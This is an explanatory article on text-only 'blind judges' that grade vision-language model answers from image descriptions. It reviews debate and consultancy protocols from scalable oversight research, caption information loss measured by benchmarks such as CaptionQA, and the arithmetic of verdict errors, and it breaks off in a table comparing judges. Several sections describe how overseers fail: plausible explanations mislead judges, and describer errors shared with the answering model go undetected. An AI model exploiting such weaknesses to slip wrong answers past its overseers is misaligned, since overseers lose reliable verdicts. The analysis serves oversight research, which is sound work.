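# Blind judges of visual answers: supervising vision-language models through text descriptions of images

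## What a blind judge is and why one would be used

A blind judge is a language model or a person that evaluates an answer about an image without seeing the image. It reads the question, the candidate answers and, usually, an account written by a model that saw the image.

*Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) introduces its experiment with a photograph of people in a boat on a canal and the question "Is the blue umbrella under the black umbrella?" Two models see the photograph, and one answers yes while the other answers no. A third model has to choose between them without seeing the photograph. It gets a description from each model and a transcript of their argument. Both descriptions open with the boat, its colours and the water around it, and neither opening mentions an umbrella.

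The resulting explanation answers yes. It puts the black umbrella at the front of the boat and the blue one directly below, partly hidden. It reads like an eyewitness account because the model that wrote it, which was also blind, had instructions to write as if it could see the image. Adhikari and Lapata do not give the correct answer, so anyone who has only the explanation is in roughly the same position as the judge.

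The task is visual question answering, or answering a question about an image. The two disputants are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A model called the describer writes the description, the text that stands in for the image. A sighted judge is one that receives the image.

Research on blind judges belongs mostly to scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker or less informed overseer can supervise a more capable model. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compares the two protocols most relevant here, debate and consultancy. In debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. Geoffrey Irving and others proposed debate in 2018, hoping that each side would expose the flaws in the other's argument well enough for a judge to choose correctly on a question it could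 not have answered alone. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer and the judge questions it before deciding.

### Four arrangements that share a name

The phrase "text-only judge" covers at least four arrangements, and results from one do not apply to the others. The easiest way to distinguish them is to list what the judge reads in each.

The simplest blind judge sees only the question $q$ and the answers $a_1, a_2$, so it must rely on general knowledge or the way the answers are worded. An early example appears in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the vision-language model LLaVA. On ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, LLaVA scored 90.92 percent and a text-only GPT-4 scored 82.69 percent. When the two disagreed, GPT-4 received the question again with both answers and gave a final answer. This raised accuracy to 92.53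 percent.

A judge that cannot see images can correct a model that can because, according to Liu and colleagues, some questions come with an image but do not need it. Their breakdown by question type supports this explanation. The gain from using the judge was about one point on questions with an image (88.00 to 88.99) and nearly three points on questions with no accompanying context (90.66 to 93.52).

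With a description $d$ of the image, the judge has something to check an answer against. The same paper also tested this setup, in a benchmark called LLaVA-Bench. GPT-4 read the question, a text account of the image and two competing answers, and rated each answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. People had written captions and marked object locations for 30 images from the COCO photo collection, and had written detailed descriptions of another 24 images. Even a careful description can leave the question open. One of the 24 images shows a full refrigerator, and one question about it is whether it holds strawberry-flavoured yogurt. LLaVA answered yes. Liu and colleagues count this as an error, since the fridge held yogurt and, separately, strawberries. But their description also lists a small yogurt cup of unknown brand and flavour, so a judge that kept strictly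 to the description could not have ruled out strawberry yogurt.

In a debate like the one about the umbrellas, the judge has rival descriptions and arguments. Adhikari and Lapata write its verdict as

$$\psi = J(t, q, d_1, d_2),$$

where $t$ is the transcript and $d_1, d_2$ are the debaters' own descriptions. The image appears nowhere on the right-hand side. What this judge gains over one with a single description is contradiction. If one account has the blue umbrella below and the other has it beside, at least one of them is wrong, and the judge knows where to press. It still doesn't know which one. And where both describers make the same mistake, there is no contradiction to notice. Consultancy sits between these two arrangements, since the judge can ask questions but the answers come from the model that wrote the only description.

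In the remaining arrangement, the grader also works without the image, but it holds the correct answer $a^*$ and compares the model's answer with it. *VisionThink* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model with such a grader. Exact matching by rule fails on open-ended questions because a right answer can take many forms, so a language model compares the answer with the reference in text and returns a reward of 0 or 1. The researchers left the image out to keep the weaknesses of vision models out of the grading. That is sensible, but it also means that the grader supervises no visual claim, since it relies on a reference answer from someone who has already looked at the image.

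For one benchmark, *Describe, Don't Ask* (2026) tells the language model used in grading that it does not see the image and must not judge whether the answer is right. The model only copies out the final answer, which is then scored against the reference.

Whether a grader with a reference is still a blind judge depends on where the reference came from. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) uses a grader that reads the question, a "visual truth" label and the model's answer. The paper reports several checks on the grader but notes that none of them establishes that every generated label is correct. If a model produced the label by looking at the image, the label is in effect a one-line description, and the grader is a blind judge relying on that description.

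### How the practice began

In 2023 researchers used text-only judges for visual answers mostly out of necessity, because the strongest available judge, GPT-4, accepted only text through its public interface. Liu and colleagues also generated LLaVA's training conversations by giving text-only GPT-4 captions and object locations in place of the images. GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers in LLaVA-Bench, using the same kind of text that the judge later read. LLaVA's score of 85.1 percent on the COCO images was its rating relative to those reference answers. If LLaVA correctly described something that the annotators had left out, that detail was missing from both the reference answer and the text given to the judge.

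The reward model in LLaVA-RLHF, from later the same year, received both captions and the image, so it was not a blind judge, though it is sometimes mistaken for one. (A reward model scores answers during training, and the model in training learns to raise its score.) In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) found in early runs that their reward model sometimes missed things in an answer that were not in the picture. They then gave it five human-written COCO captions alongside the image, or written rationales for questions from another dataset. With a reward model of the same size, adding this text modestly raised the trained model's score on their hallucination benchmark, MMHal-Bench, from 1.8 to 2.1.

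The blind grader in that paper is part of its benchmark, MMHal-Bench, which has 96 questions. Text-only GPT-4 rated the responses using the names of the object categories in the image and a human-written answer. Sun and colleagues report that it agreed with human judgments in 94 percent of cases, for responses from two models. They had selected questions on which one of those models, a version of LLaVA, hallucinated. A grader that called everything a hallucination would therefore also have agreed with people quite often on that model's responses.

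Blind judges did not stay necessary for long. By November 2023, *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (2023) had used a version of GPT-4 with image input to score captions directly, and the model's ratings correlated significantly with those of human experts. Benchmarks for sighted judges soon followed, and *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) traces them from MLLM-as-a-Judge in 2024 onwards.

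### Why anyone still keeps the judge blind

The most practical reason to use a blind judge is to save computation. Yang and colleagues count 2,678 visual tokens (the units in which a model takes in an image) for one 2048-by-1024 phone photo in the model Qwen2.5-VL, up from 576 in the older LLaVA 1.5. Their training run sampled sixteen responses to each prompt. A sighted judge that read such a photo again for every response would process about 43,000 visual tokens per prompt, while a blind judge could reuse one description sixteen times. The saving depends on that reuse. In a debate, two models look at the image and argue over two rounds before the judge reads anything, and Adhikari and Lapata list the many model calls as a drawback of their method.

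Safety researchers have a different reason to use a blind judge. They worry about a model having evidence that its overseer lacks or cannot take in. Hiding an image from the judge is an easy way to create that situation today, and the experimenters can still look at the image to find out who was right. Earlier debate experiments did the same with text, letting the debaters read a long article while the judge saw only short quotations from it. Kenton and colleagues fairly call this judge "artificially" limited. An overseer of very capable systems will probably fall short in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to evidence, and hiding an image reproduces only the lack of access.

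Blind people face this limit in daily life. When they ask a phone what is in front of them, they have to decide whether to act on a description they cannot check by looking. In *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, Kim, An and colleagues (2025) worked with blind and low-vision participants to study what such descriptions should contain to help them get around, and argue that existing automatic evaluators do not capture these needs. A sighted model cannot be relied on to check the descriptions for them either. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven sighted judges on assistance for blind users. The strongest, GPT-5.4, reached 52.6 percent accuracy at diagnosing what had gone wrong in responses with a single failure.

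### Lacking information and lacking skill

That last result suggests that showing a judge the image could fix only the failures caused by missing information, since a judge can also fail when it has the facts it needs.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) measured the second kind of failure. The study planted one error in each of a set of good answers about images and checked whether a sighted judge marked the altered answer down. One type of error swaps a spatial relation, so that a book under a table becomes a book on top of it, much like the umbrella question. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5, all leading models in early 2026. In some settings they missed more than half of the errors, and fine-grained spatial errors were among the hardest to catch. They did worse when a second part of the study ran the same test on generated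 images. More reasoning did not consistently help. Sometimes a judge named the error in its written justification but did not lower the score, a failure that more information would not have fixed.

Whether a bad judge lacks information or skill affects how to help it, because a protocol that makes up for missing information may do nothing for missing skill. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, debate helped when the judge had not read an article that the debaters had. The judge did better with debate than when it answered with no article and no help, but no better than when it was given the article. On most tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters and was merely the weaker model, debate brought little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. In LLaVA-RLHF, captions were used to make up for missing skill, since the reward model had the image but could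 not make good enough use of it.

Adhikari and Lapata's judge clearly lacks information rather than reasoning ability. It is a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, trained to reason at length, and it judges debaters with 7 billion each. The abstract of an earlier version, *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), described the aim as having "weaker" models supervise "stronger" ones. The published abstract instead has "blind" models supervising "sighted" ones, which is better wording because the judge is probably a more capable reasoner than the debaters. Its successes are therefore weak evidence about overseers who also reason less well than the models they supervise.

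### What "reliable" has to mean

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of any of these judges. Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's answers is right, and that the judge accepts right answers with probability $\alpha$ and wrong ones with probability $\beta$. Its verdicts are then correct at the rate

$$p\,\alpha + (1-p)(1-\beta).$$

A judge that accepts everything has $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and accuracy $p$. If the model is right nine times in ten, this judge is 90 percent accurate but catches no wrong answers. Any judge with $\alpha = \beta$ is equally unable to separate right answers from wrong ones, however often it rejects answers, because the share of right answers among those it accepts is $p\alpha / (p\alpha + (1-p)\beta)$, which simplifies to $p$.

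Kenton and colleagues observed this case in what they call open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. Their judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Training a model on such verdicts would reward wrong answers as much as right ones.

A reliable blind judge must therefore agree with right answers (high $\alpha$) and reject wrong ones (low $\beta$). The wrong answers used to measure $\beta$ must include those where the describer made the same mistake, because the description then supports the wrong answer.

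## How much of an image survives in a description

If no description of the canal photograph gives the umbrellas' positions, a blind judge cannot work out from the text which one is lower. Information theory makes this limit precise, and several recent benchmarks measure how much of an image is lost in its description.

### The data processing inequality

Let $X$ be the image, $D$ the description and $Y$ some fact about the scene, such as which umbrella is lower. The mutual information $I(Y;D)$ is the average amount by which reading $D$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

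$$I(Y;D) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid D).$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before reading, in bits, and $H(Y \mid D)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. A fact with four equally likely values starts with two bits of uncertainty. If the describer works from the image alone, then

$$I(Y;D) \le I(Y;X).$$

This is the data processing inequality, and its proof is short. One can add up the information that the image and the description jointly give about $Y$ in either order:

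$$I(Y;X) + I(Y;D \mid X) = I(Y;D) + I(Y;X \mid D).$$

The term $I(Y;D \mid X)$ is zero, because someone who has the image learns nothing more about $Y$ from a description made from it. So $I(Y;D) = I(Y;X) - I(Y;X \mid D)$. The last term is the information lost, which is what someone who has read the description would still learn about $Y$ by looking at the image. This loss depends on $Y$, so the same description can lose nothing relevant to one question and everything relevant to another.

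The inequality assumes that the description is made from the image alone. A describer's general knowledge does not break the inequality, because that knowledge is the same whichever photograph arrives. A second photograph of the same boat, or a note from someone who had stood on the bank, could break it. The inequality also applies to debates. If both debaters saw only this image, their descriptions and arguments together cannot contain more information about the umbrellas than the image does.

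The inequality implies that an ideal guesser is at least as accurate with the image as with the description, since it could write the description itself. Actual judges are not ideal guessers, and a describer can help one by naming a rare bird that the judge would not have recognised in the photograph. So a blind judge with a good describer may well beat a weak sighted one.

The number of bits also doesn't determine the judge's accuracy. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers and the description supplies one of the two bits needed. If it rules out two answers and leaves the other two equally likely, the best guess is right half the time. If it makes one answer 81 percent likely and splits the rest evenly, it also supplies about one bit, but the best guess is right 81 percent of the time. These are the lowest and highest accuracies possible with one bit. Mutual information doesn't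 measure truthfulness either. A describer that always swaps left and right loses no information about them, but a judge who takes its descriptions literally will get every left-right question wrong.

Since no usable description can include everything, a describer has to choose. Chen, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes for Good Image Captions?*, treat this as a compression problem. In their account a good description maximises

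$$I(D;T) - \beta H(D),$$

where $T$ is the content that the task requires, $H(D)$ is the entropy of the description, which grows roughly with its length, and $\beta$ sets the price of extra words. They represent meaning as a long list of atomic facts and subtract the image's values from the description's. A negative difference is an omission, and a positive one is something the picture does not contain. A misreport, such as calling a blue umbrella green, produces one of each.

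In their formulation, the importance of each fact depends on the image. That suits descriptions written without a particular question in mind. For a judge, importance depends on the question, so a describer working beforehand can only guess which facts will matter.

### Answering from the caption

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough measurement of how much information is lost when a caption replaces an image. A vision-language model writes a caption for an image without seeing any questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then answers multiple-choice questions using only that caption. The benchmark has 33,027 questions on 657 images, about 50 per image, in four domains: everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages, and "embodied AI" (mostly frames from datasets for robots and wearable cameras).

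Three OpenAI models wrote questions about 69 kinds of information, which experts had listed with help from GPT-5. To screen out questions that need no image, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B answer each one ten times without the image or caption, shuffling the options each time. They discarded any question it got right clearly more often than chance. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the remaining questions with the image. The researchers kept the questions on which both models matched the recorded answer, and people reviewed the rest. In samples of 50 questions per domain, 95 to 100 percent of the final answers were correct.

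The screening matters because some kinds of question can be answered with little information from the image. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) scores tasks completed from the original image and again by way of a caption. On questions that ask for an explanation, the score is 89.8 with the image and 84.0 with captions from Show and Tell, a 2015 model. On questions about species, brands or product models, the score is 66.3 with the image and 39.6 with Show and Tell captions. Even Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best captioner shown, reaches only 55.8 on these questions. A benchmark made up mostly of explanation questions would make captions look nearly as good as images.

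On every question except yes/no ones, CaptionQA's reader can also choose "Cannot answer from the caption". A careful blind judge likewise needs to abstain when the description doesn't contain the answer. Given no caption, CaptionQA's reader abstained only 92.61 percent of the time and picked an answer in the other 7 percent or so of cases. GPT-5 was somewhat better at abstaining but about a hundred times slower.

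The headline score gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $1/K + 0.05$ for abstaining on a question with $K$ options. Abstaining on a four-option question therefore earns 0.30, so a caption with no useful content scores about 30 out of 100. Mistral Small 3.1, whose captions made the reader abstain almost every time, scored 33.8. GPT-5 scored 90.3, which corresponds to about 88.7 percent of questions answered correctly.

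GPT-5 answers close to 98 percent of questions correctly from the image itself and about 89 percent from a description, so the share without a right answer rises from roughly 2 percent to 11. Among the strong proprietary models that Yang and colleagues compared, the loss in accuracy ranges from 9.2 to 16.4 points. Among open models, it ranges from about 11 points for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B to 32.4 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. The table shows the loss by domain, in percentage points.

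| Describer | Everyday photographs | Documents | Shopping pages | Embodied AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.4 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 17.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 34.1 | 28.7 | 25.0 | 41.8 |

These gaps include more than what the captions lost. Each model answers from the image, but Qwen2.5-72B answers from the caption, so any difference in how well the two models answer questions also affects the gap. GPT-5 also helped decide which questions to keep, which partly accounts for its 98 percent. These two problems less easily explain the pattern across domains. Every model in the table loses most on embodied AI, and nearly all of them lose least on shopping pages, where much of what matters is a single product and some printed text.

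Spatial questions had the lowest scores of any category in everyday photographs, averaging 62.8 across all the models. Within that category, relative position scored about 58, orientation 52 and distance 45. Answers like the one about the umbrellas are therefore likely to be hard to judge from a description. One of the hardest questions in the benchmark was whether an umbrella-like canopy above a scooter is open or closed. It is open, but the reader did not get this right from any of the 24 models' captions.

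A model that answers questions about images well may still describe them poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and LLaVA-OneVision-7B are 1.1 points apart when they answer from the image, but 17.2 points apart when a reader has to answer from their captions alone. Anyone choosing a describer for a blind judge should therefore test its descriptions rather than rely on its visual question answering scores.

### Silence and wrong answers

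The abstention rates roughly separate omissions from wrong answers. On the embodied AI images, with the prompt "Describe this image in detail", GPT-5's captions led to 84.2 percent right answers and 9.1 percent abstentions, leaving about 7 percent wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 57.1 and 35.8 percent, which also leaves about 7 percent wrong. These remainders are approximate because the abstention rate appears to cover only the questions that offered the option to abstain. The large gap in right answers between the two models comes almost entirely from what Claude's captions left out.

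With GPT-5's captions of documents, by contrast, the reader answered 90.1 percent of questions correctly and abstained on only 2.5 percent, so about three quarters of the failures were wrong answers. Some of these must be due to GPT-5 misreporting the document, but others could be due to the reader's own mistakes or to the small share of flawed questions that passed the checks.

Omissions account for an even larger share of failures in video, where there is far more to leave out. In *OmniFysics-Captioner Technical Report* (2026), GPT-5.6 answered questions about each video from a single caption and could choose "Not Mentioned". With captions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, it chose the right answer 42.6 percent of the time and "Not Mentioned" 53.9 percent of the time, so only 3.5 percent of its answers were wrong.

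An omission is the safer of the two failures for a judge that can abstain, because it can at least notice a gap in the text. Many blind judges cannot abstain. A judge that must choose between two debaters will choose one even when the descriptions don't settle the question.

### Longer descriptions and fuller instructions

Asking for longer captions is an obvious remedy for omissions, but it helped only up to a point when Yang and colleagues tested three prompts. A request for a very short caption produced 21 words on average, "Describe this image in detail" produced 317, and a request for a very long and comprehensive caption produced 471. Accuracy, averaged over the benchmark's 25 broad categories, rose by 33.8 points from 21 words to 317, but by only 0.35 from 317 to 471, with no category changing by more than about two points in that second step.

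So the extra 150 words mostly did not contain the missing facts. With the first increase in length, scores rose 41 to 56 points for text on shopping pages and document structure, but 6 to 34 points for the embodied AI categories. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models had seen the information in documents and only needed room to write it down, but missed it in the robotics images even when they wrote at length.

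A fourth prompt listed the kinds of information that mattered in each domain, such as object presence or colour, and asked the model to describe the image from those perspectives. Someone preparing descriptions for a judge might sensibly do the same. This prompt produced the longest captions, at about 650 words, but accuracy was lower than with the very long captions in 23 of the 25 categories, and 10.8 points lower on average across all 25. The supplementary material suggests that the list led models to make up details. GPT-5's results on documents point to omission instead. Its accuracy fell from 89.1 to 65.4 percent, and most of that fall came from a rise in abstentions from 3.1 to 24.1 percent. The main text gives a better explanation, which is that models copied the format of the list and wrote little under each item. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost less than two points on the same documents,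 so the size of the loss depends a good deal on the model.

Older results also show that longer descriptions don't always preserve more of an image. Chen and colleagues had a text-only model use captions to answer 5,000 questions about COCO photographs. Detailed captions from the small model MobileVLM-v2 led to worse answers than single sentences from InternVL. Captions from several models also led to better answers than captions from human annotators. Human captions, which the earliest blind judges relied on, are therefore not an upper limit on how much a description can preserve.

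Choosing what to mention matters most when space is short. *RubiCap* (Huang, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) ran CaptionQA with descriptions limited to between 100 and 600 words. Its training method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 12 points at the 100-word limit. The trained model beat a 32-billion-parameter model without this training at limits up to 300 words, and the two were level from 400 words.

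### Newer describers and finer questions

Yang and colleagues published the benchmark at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, but all 24 entries on the project's CaptionQA leaderboard, which GPT-5 leads, date from November 2025. Later scores from other groups are not consistent with the leaderboard. In *Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning*, Ji, Jin and colleagues (2026) report 80.41 for Qwen3-VL-8B, which scores 86.2 on the leaderboard. In the same set-up, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B scored 82.92, and an 8B model they had trained to write better captions scored 84.24.

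Ji and colleagues also gave a text-only reader captions in place of the images for four other benchmarks. Training the describer raised the reader's score on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, from 69.2 to 79.1. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the score rose from 47.1 to 50.1, and no describer they tried brought it above 51. Descriptions of documents lose less once the describer learns to transcribe well. Training seems to help less with perception questions, perhaps because their answers are hard to put into words.

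*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which is from a different group than *RubiCap*, uses a finer set of questions. It divides 346 images into regions, including the background, and has a language model answer 25,650 questions, about 74 per image, from captions alone. The questions cover details such as counts, camera angle and surface texture, and the language model can answer "Uncertain". Captions from the 13 models tested differed widely in how much of this detail they covered. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the notes on each region, and it wrote the questions with GPT-5.5, so the questions are unlikely to test a detail that both models overlooked.

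How much of an image survives in a description can be measured only against a particular set of questions, because someone can always ask a more detailed question about a photograph. A blind judge has to determine whether the description preserves the fact in dispute.

### Descriptions written for the question

The smaller an object is, the less likely it is to survive in a description. In *GEASS*, Li and Zhang (2026) asked models two questions about each photograph in a set from COCO, one about the whole scene and one about an object covering less than 5 percent of the picture. The models saw the image and read a general description they had written of it. For one version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, adding the description raised accuracy on whole-scene questions from 63.5 to 67.4 percent and lowered it on small-object questions from 68.0 to 58.4 percent.

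On questions about small objects, the four models gained 5 to 7 points when the description mentioned the object and lost 10 to 14.5 points when it did not. In one example, the question is about the colour of a milk jug's cap, which the description never mentions. A model that could see the cap still abandoned its correct answer. A blind judge, which has only the description, would have no way to tell the colour.

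The natural response is to show the describer the question first. Li and Zhang point to earlier methods that do this, such as GeReA, which prompts a model for captions aimed at the question. The compression argument also supports this approach, since a general caption of 300 words has to serve 50 questions, while a targeted one can use every word for a single question. CaptionQA's checklist prompt failed, but it named kinds of information and did not include the question, so its failure is not evidence against targeted captions.

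But a judge needs a description in order to check an answer, and that changes the calculation. Let $A$ be the answer under judgment. What the description contributes beyond the answer itself is

$$I(Y;D \mid A),$$

the information about the truth that remains in $D$ for someone who already knows $A$. Suppose the model that answered "yes" to the umbrella question also writes the description, and writes "The blue umbrella is under the black umbrella." The sentence is the answer in another form, so this quantity is zero, however good the model's eyesight. A judge that trusts the description will accept every answer the model gives, right or wrong, which is the useless judge with $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

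A general description that never mentions the umbrellas also doesn't help the judge with this question. Such a judge is hard to design because a description written without reference to the question tends to omit the disputed fact, and the more closely a description fits the question, the more it restates the disputed answer.

A middle option is to tell the describer only that the question concerns umbrellas, and have it report how many there are, their colours, where each one is in the frame and which one hides part of another. A judge could then work out the relation and compare it with the answer. This would expose a model that saw the umbrellas correctly but drew the wrong conclusion, though not one that saw them wrongly, because the same misperception would go into the report. It is hard to tell from CaptionQA how often models make the first kind of error, because its checks sent questions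 that required much reasoning to human reviewers to fix or discard.

When text captures only part of an image, someone must also foresee which details will matter. Ji and colleagues describe an image with four columns of car listings and a caption that mentions two. A model with access to the image had written the criteria for checking the caption. The relevant criterion required only that the caption mention a grid of cars, so the judge, working from text, passed it.

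The alternative is to have a different model write the targeted description. The description $D$ then no longer follows from the answer $A$, and the two can conflict. But the second model has in effect also answered the question, so the judge has two rival accounts, as in a debate.

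## How description errors become wrong verdicts

Suppose two answers disagree about a fact with only two possible values, such as whether the blue umbrella is above or below the black one. The description reports this fact correctly with probability $p$, omits it with probability $o$ or misreports it with probability $e$, and the three add up to 1. When the description states the fact, rightly or wrongly, the judge takes the statement as written with probability $a$. When the fact is missing, the judge guesses and is right with probability $g$. Its accuracy is

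$$pa + og + e(1-a).$$

The last term covers a lucky accident. A judge that misreads a false statement about a two-valued fact ends up with the true value.

For example, with invented numbers, let $p = 0.85$, $o = 0.10$, $e = 0.05$, $a = 0.95$ and $g = 0.6$. The three terms are then 0.8075, 0.06 and 0.0025, so the judge is right 87 percent of the time. The values of $p$ and $o$ are close to the results for GPT-5's captions on CaptionQA's embodied AI images.

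With a perfect description this judge would be right 95 percent of the time, so description errors lower its accuracy by 8 points. Each percentage point of omissions lowers accuracy by $a - g = 0.35$ points, and each percentage point of misreports lowers it by $2a - 1 = 0.90$ points. Misreports account for 4.5 of the 8 points, even though they are half as common as omissions here.

Reading the same description more carefully raises accuracy to at most 0.91, reached when $a = 1$. It lowers accuracy on the misreported facts, because a judge that never misreads gets every one of them wrong. Letting the judge abstain when the fact is missing is more useful. It would then rule on 90 percent of the questions and be right on 90 percent of those.

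An unsure describer can use the same arithmetic to decide when to leave a fact out. If its best guess is right with probability $q$, stating the guess makes the judge right with probability $qa + (1-q)(1-a)$. With the numbers above, this beats the judge's own guessing only when $q$ exceeds about 0.61. For a judge that guesses right 80 percent of the time, the threshold is about 0.83. The value of $g$ depends on the judge's general knowledge and on how the answers are worded. Informativeness bias, a preference for the more detailed answer, can push it below one half.

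### When the answer and the description share a mistake

The fact has only two values, so a judge that is right about the fact is also right about the answer. The formula therefore gives the accuracy of the verdicts, but it does not show which answers receive wrong verdicts.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. With the same probabilities as before, the descriptions misreport 50 facts. If those misreports are unrelated to the answering model's mistakes, about 5 of them fall on wrong answers, and the judge catches 87 of the 100. If all 50 fall on wrong answers, with omissions still spread evenly, the judge's accuracy is still 87 percent, but it catches only 46 or 47 of the wrong answers. For most of the wrong answers it misses, the description confirms the mistake.

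Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this overlap. They studied pairs of language models that each judge the same written claims, but the algebra holds for any two sources of error, including an answering model and a describer. If the two err at rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, they err together at the rate

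$$e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}.$$

With error rates of 10 and 5 percent, the overlap is 0.5 percent if the errors are independent and can be as high as 5 percent, so it can vary tenfold with no change in accuracy. These overlaps correspond to the 5 and 50 shared errors in the example above. At a correlation of 0.25, roughly what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text outputs of two models, about 21 errors would be shared.

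Errors the describer shares with the answering model can matter more than the average quality of the descriptions. When all 50 of the describer's misreports repeat the answering model's mistakes, the judge catches 46 or 47 of the wrong answers. With a describer that misreports 100 facts in 1,000, but independently of the answers, the judge's overall accuracy falls to 82.5 percent, yet it catches 82 or 83 of the wrong answers.

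Another illustration compares such a judge with no judge. There are again 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the judge accepts 95 percent of the right ones. In one case, the description repeats the mistake behind 80 of the wrong answers, and the judge catches the other 20. In the other case, the judge catches 80 of the 100 wrong answers.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are right |
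|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 900 | 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Misses 80 shared errors | 855 | 20 | 87.5% | 91.4% |
| Catches 80 wrong answers | 855 | 80 | 93.5% | 97.7% |

The judge that misses the shared errors is less accurate than one that accepts every answer, and it would have to catch 45 wrong answers to match it. Using it as a filter raises the share of right answers only from 90 to 91.4 percent. The 80 repeated mistakes affect only 8 percent of the descriptions, so the judge can be this inaccurate even when the describer is right about the disputed fact 92 percent of the time.

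Accuracy also hides this kind of loss in practice. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 sighted judges. When plausible explanations accompanied the answers, the judges' average accuracy fell by less than two points, but their rejection of wrong answers fell by 12.5 to 13.8 points.

### How often models make the same mistakes

An obvious precaution is to use a describer and an answering model from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this, as it found that models from the same developer or with the same base architecture made more similar errors.

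The benefit may be small, though. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of written claims. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind, that rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they were related. Measuring how much the intended pair's errors overlap is safer than assuming that models from different developers make different errors.

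Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were more correlated among individually accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors became more similar as capability rose, even after correcting for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Suppose the answering model and the describer each err on 10 percent of questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25. They share about 32 errors per 1,000 questions, or about a third of the answering model's mistakes. If both error rates halve while the correlation doubles, the shared errors fall to about 26, but that is more than half of the answering model's remaining 50 mistakes, so a blind judge would catch a smaller share of them.

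Those studies used text. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) clearly demonstrates a mistake that many models share on images. The study altered pictures of familiar subjects, for example by giving a puma a fifth leg, and asked five models whether this was an animal with four legs. All five were right every time on the original images, but their average accuracy on the altered ones was 25 percent.

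If two models are each wrong on three quarters of the altered images, both must be wrong on at least half of them. A describer with this weakness would write that the puma stands on four legs, and the judge would confirm an answer of four. Rival descriptions would not help on the images that both models get wrong.

Contradictions can expose some shared errors without labelled data. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each model separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. In their worked example, two models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs and also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10. Those 6 shared errors can be detected without labels. In the other 4, both models accept only the false claim, which without labels looks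 the same as agreement on the truth.

The same test would be easy to run on a describer, by asking whether the blue umbrella is above the black one and, separately, whether it is below. For text outputs, the test exposed between 30 and 78 percent of shared errors after the researchers removed the models' tendency to say yes. It would miss the error if a describer really does take the puma for a four-legged animal, because that describer would accept four legs and reject five.

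### Text judges compared with judges that see

The most direct comparison of judges that read a description with judges that see the material is in *VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025), where judges rated answers about videos from 1 to 5. The text judges, Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, read detailed descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The sighted judges received the video frames.

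The table gives the correlation between the judge's ratings and the intended ratings on two benchmarks that Waheed and colleagues built, VideoJudgeLLaVA and VideoJudgeVCG. The last column gives the share of cases in LongVideoBench, a set of multiple-choice questions, in which the judge rated the correct answer above a wrong one.

| Judge | Input | VideoJudgeLLaVA | VideoJudgeVCG | LongVideoBench |
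|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Description | 0.78 | 0.60 | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B | Description | 0.74 | 0.59 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | Description | 0.74 | 0.61 | 64% |
| Qwen3-14B | Description | 0.69 | 0.58 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Video | 0.76 | 0.65 | 57% |
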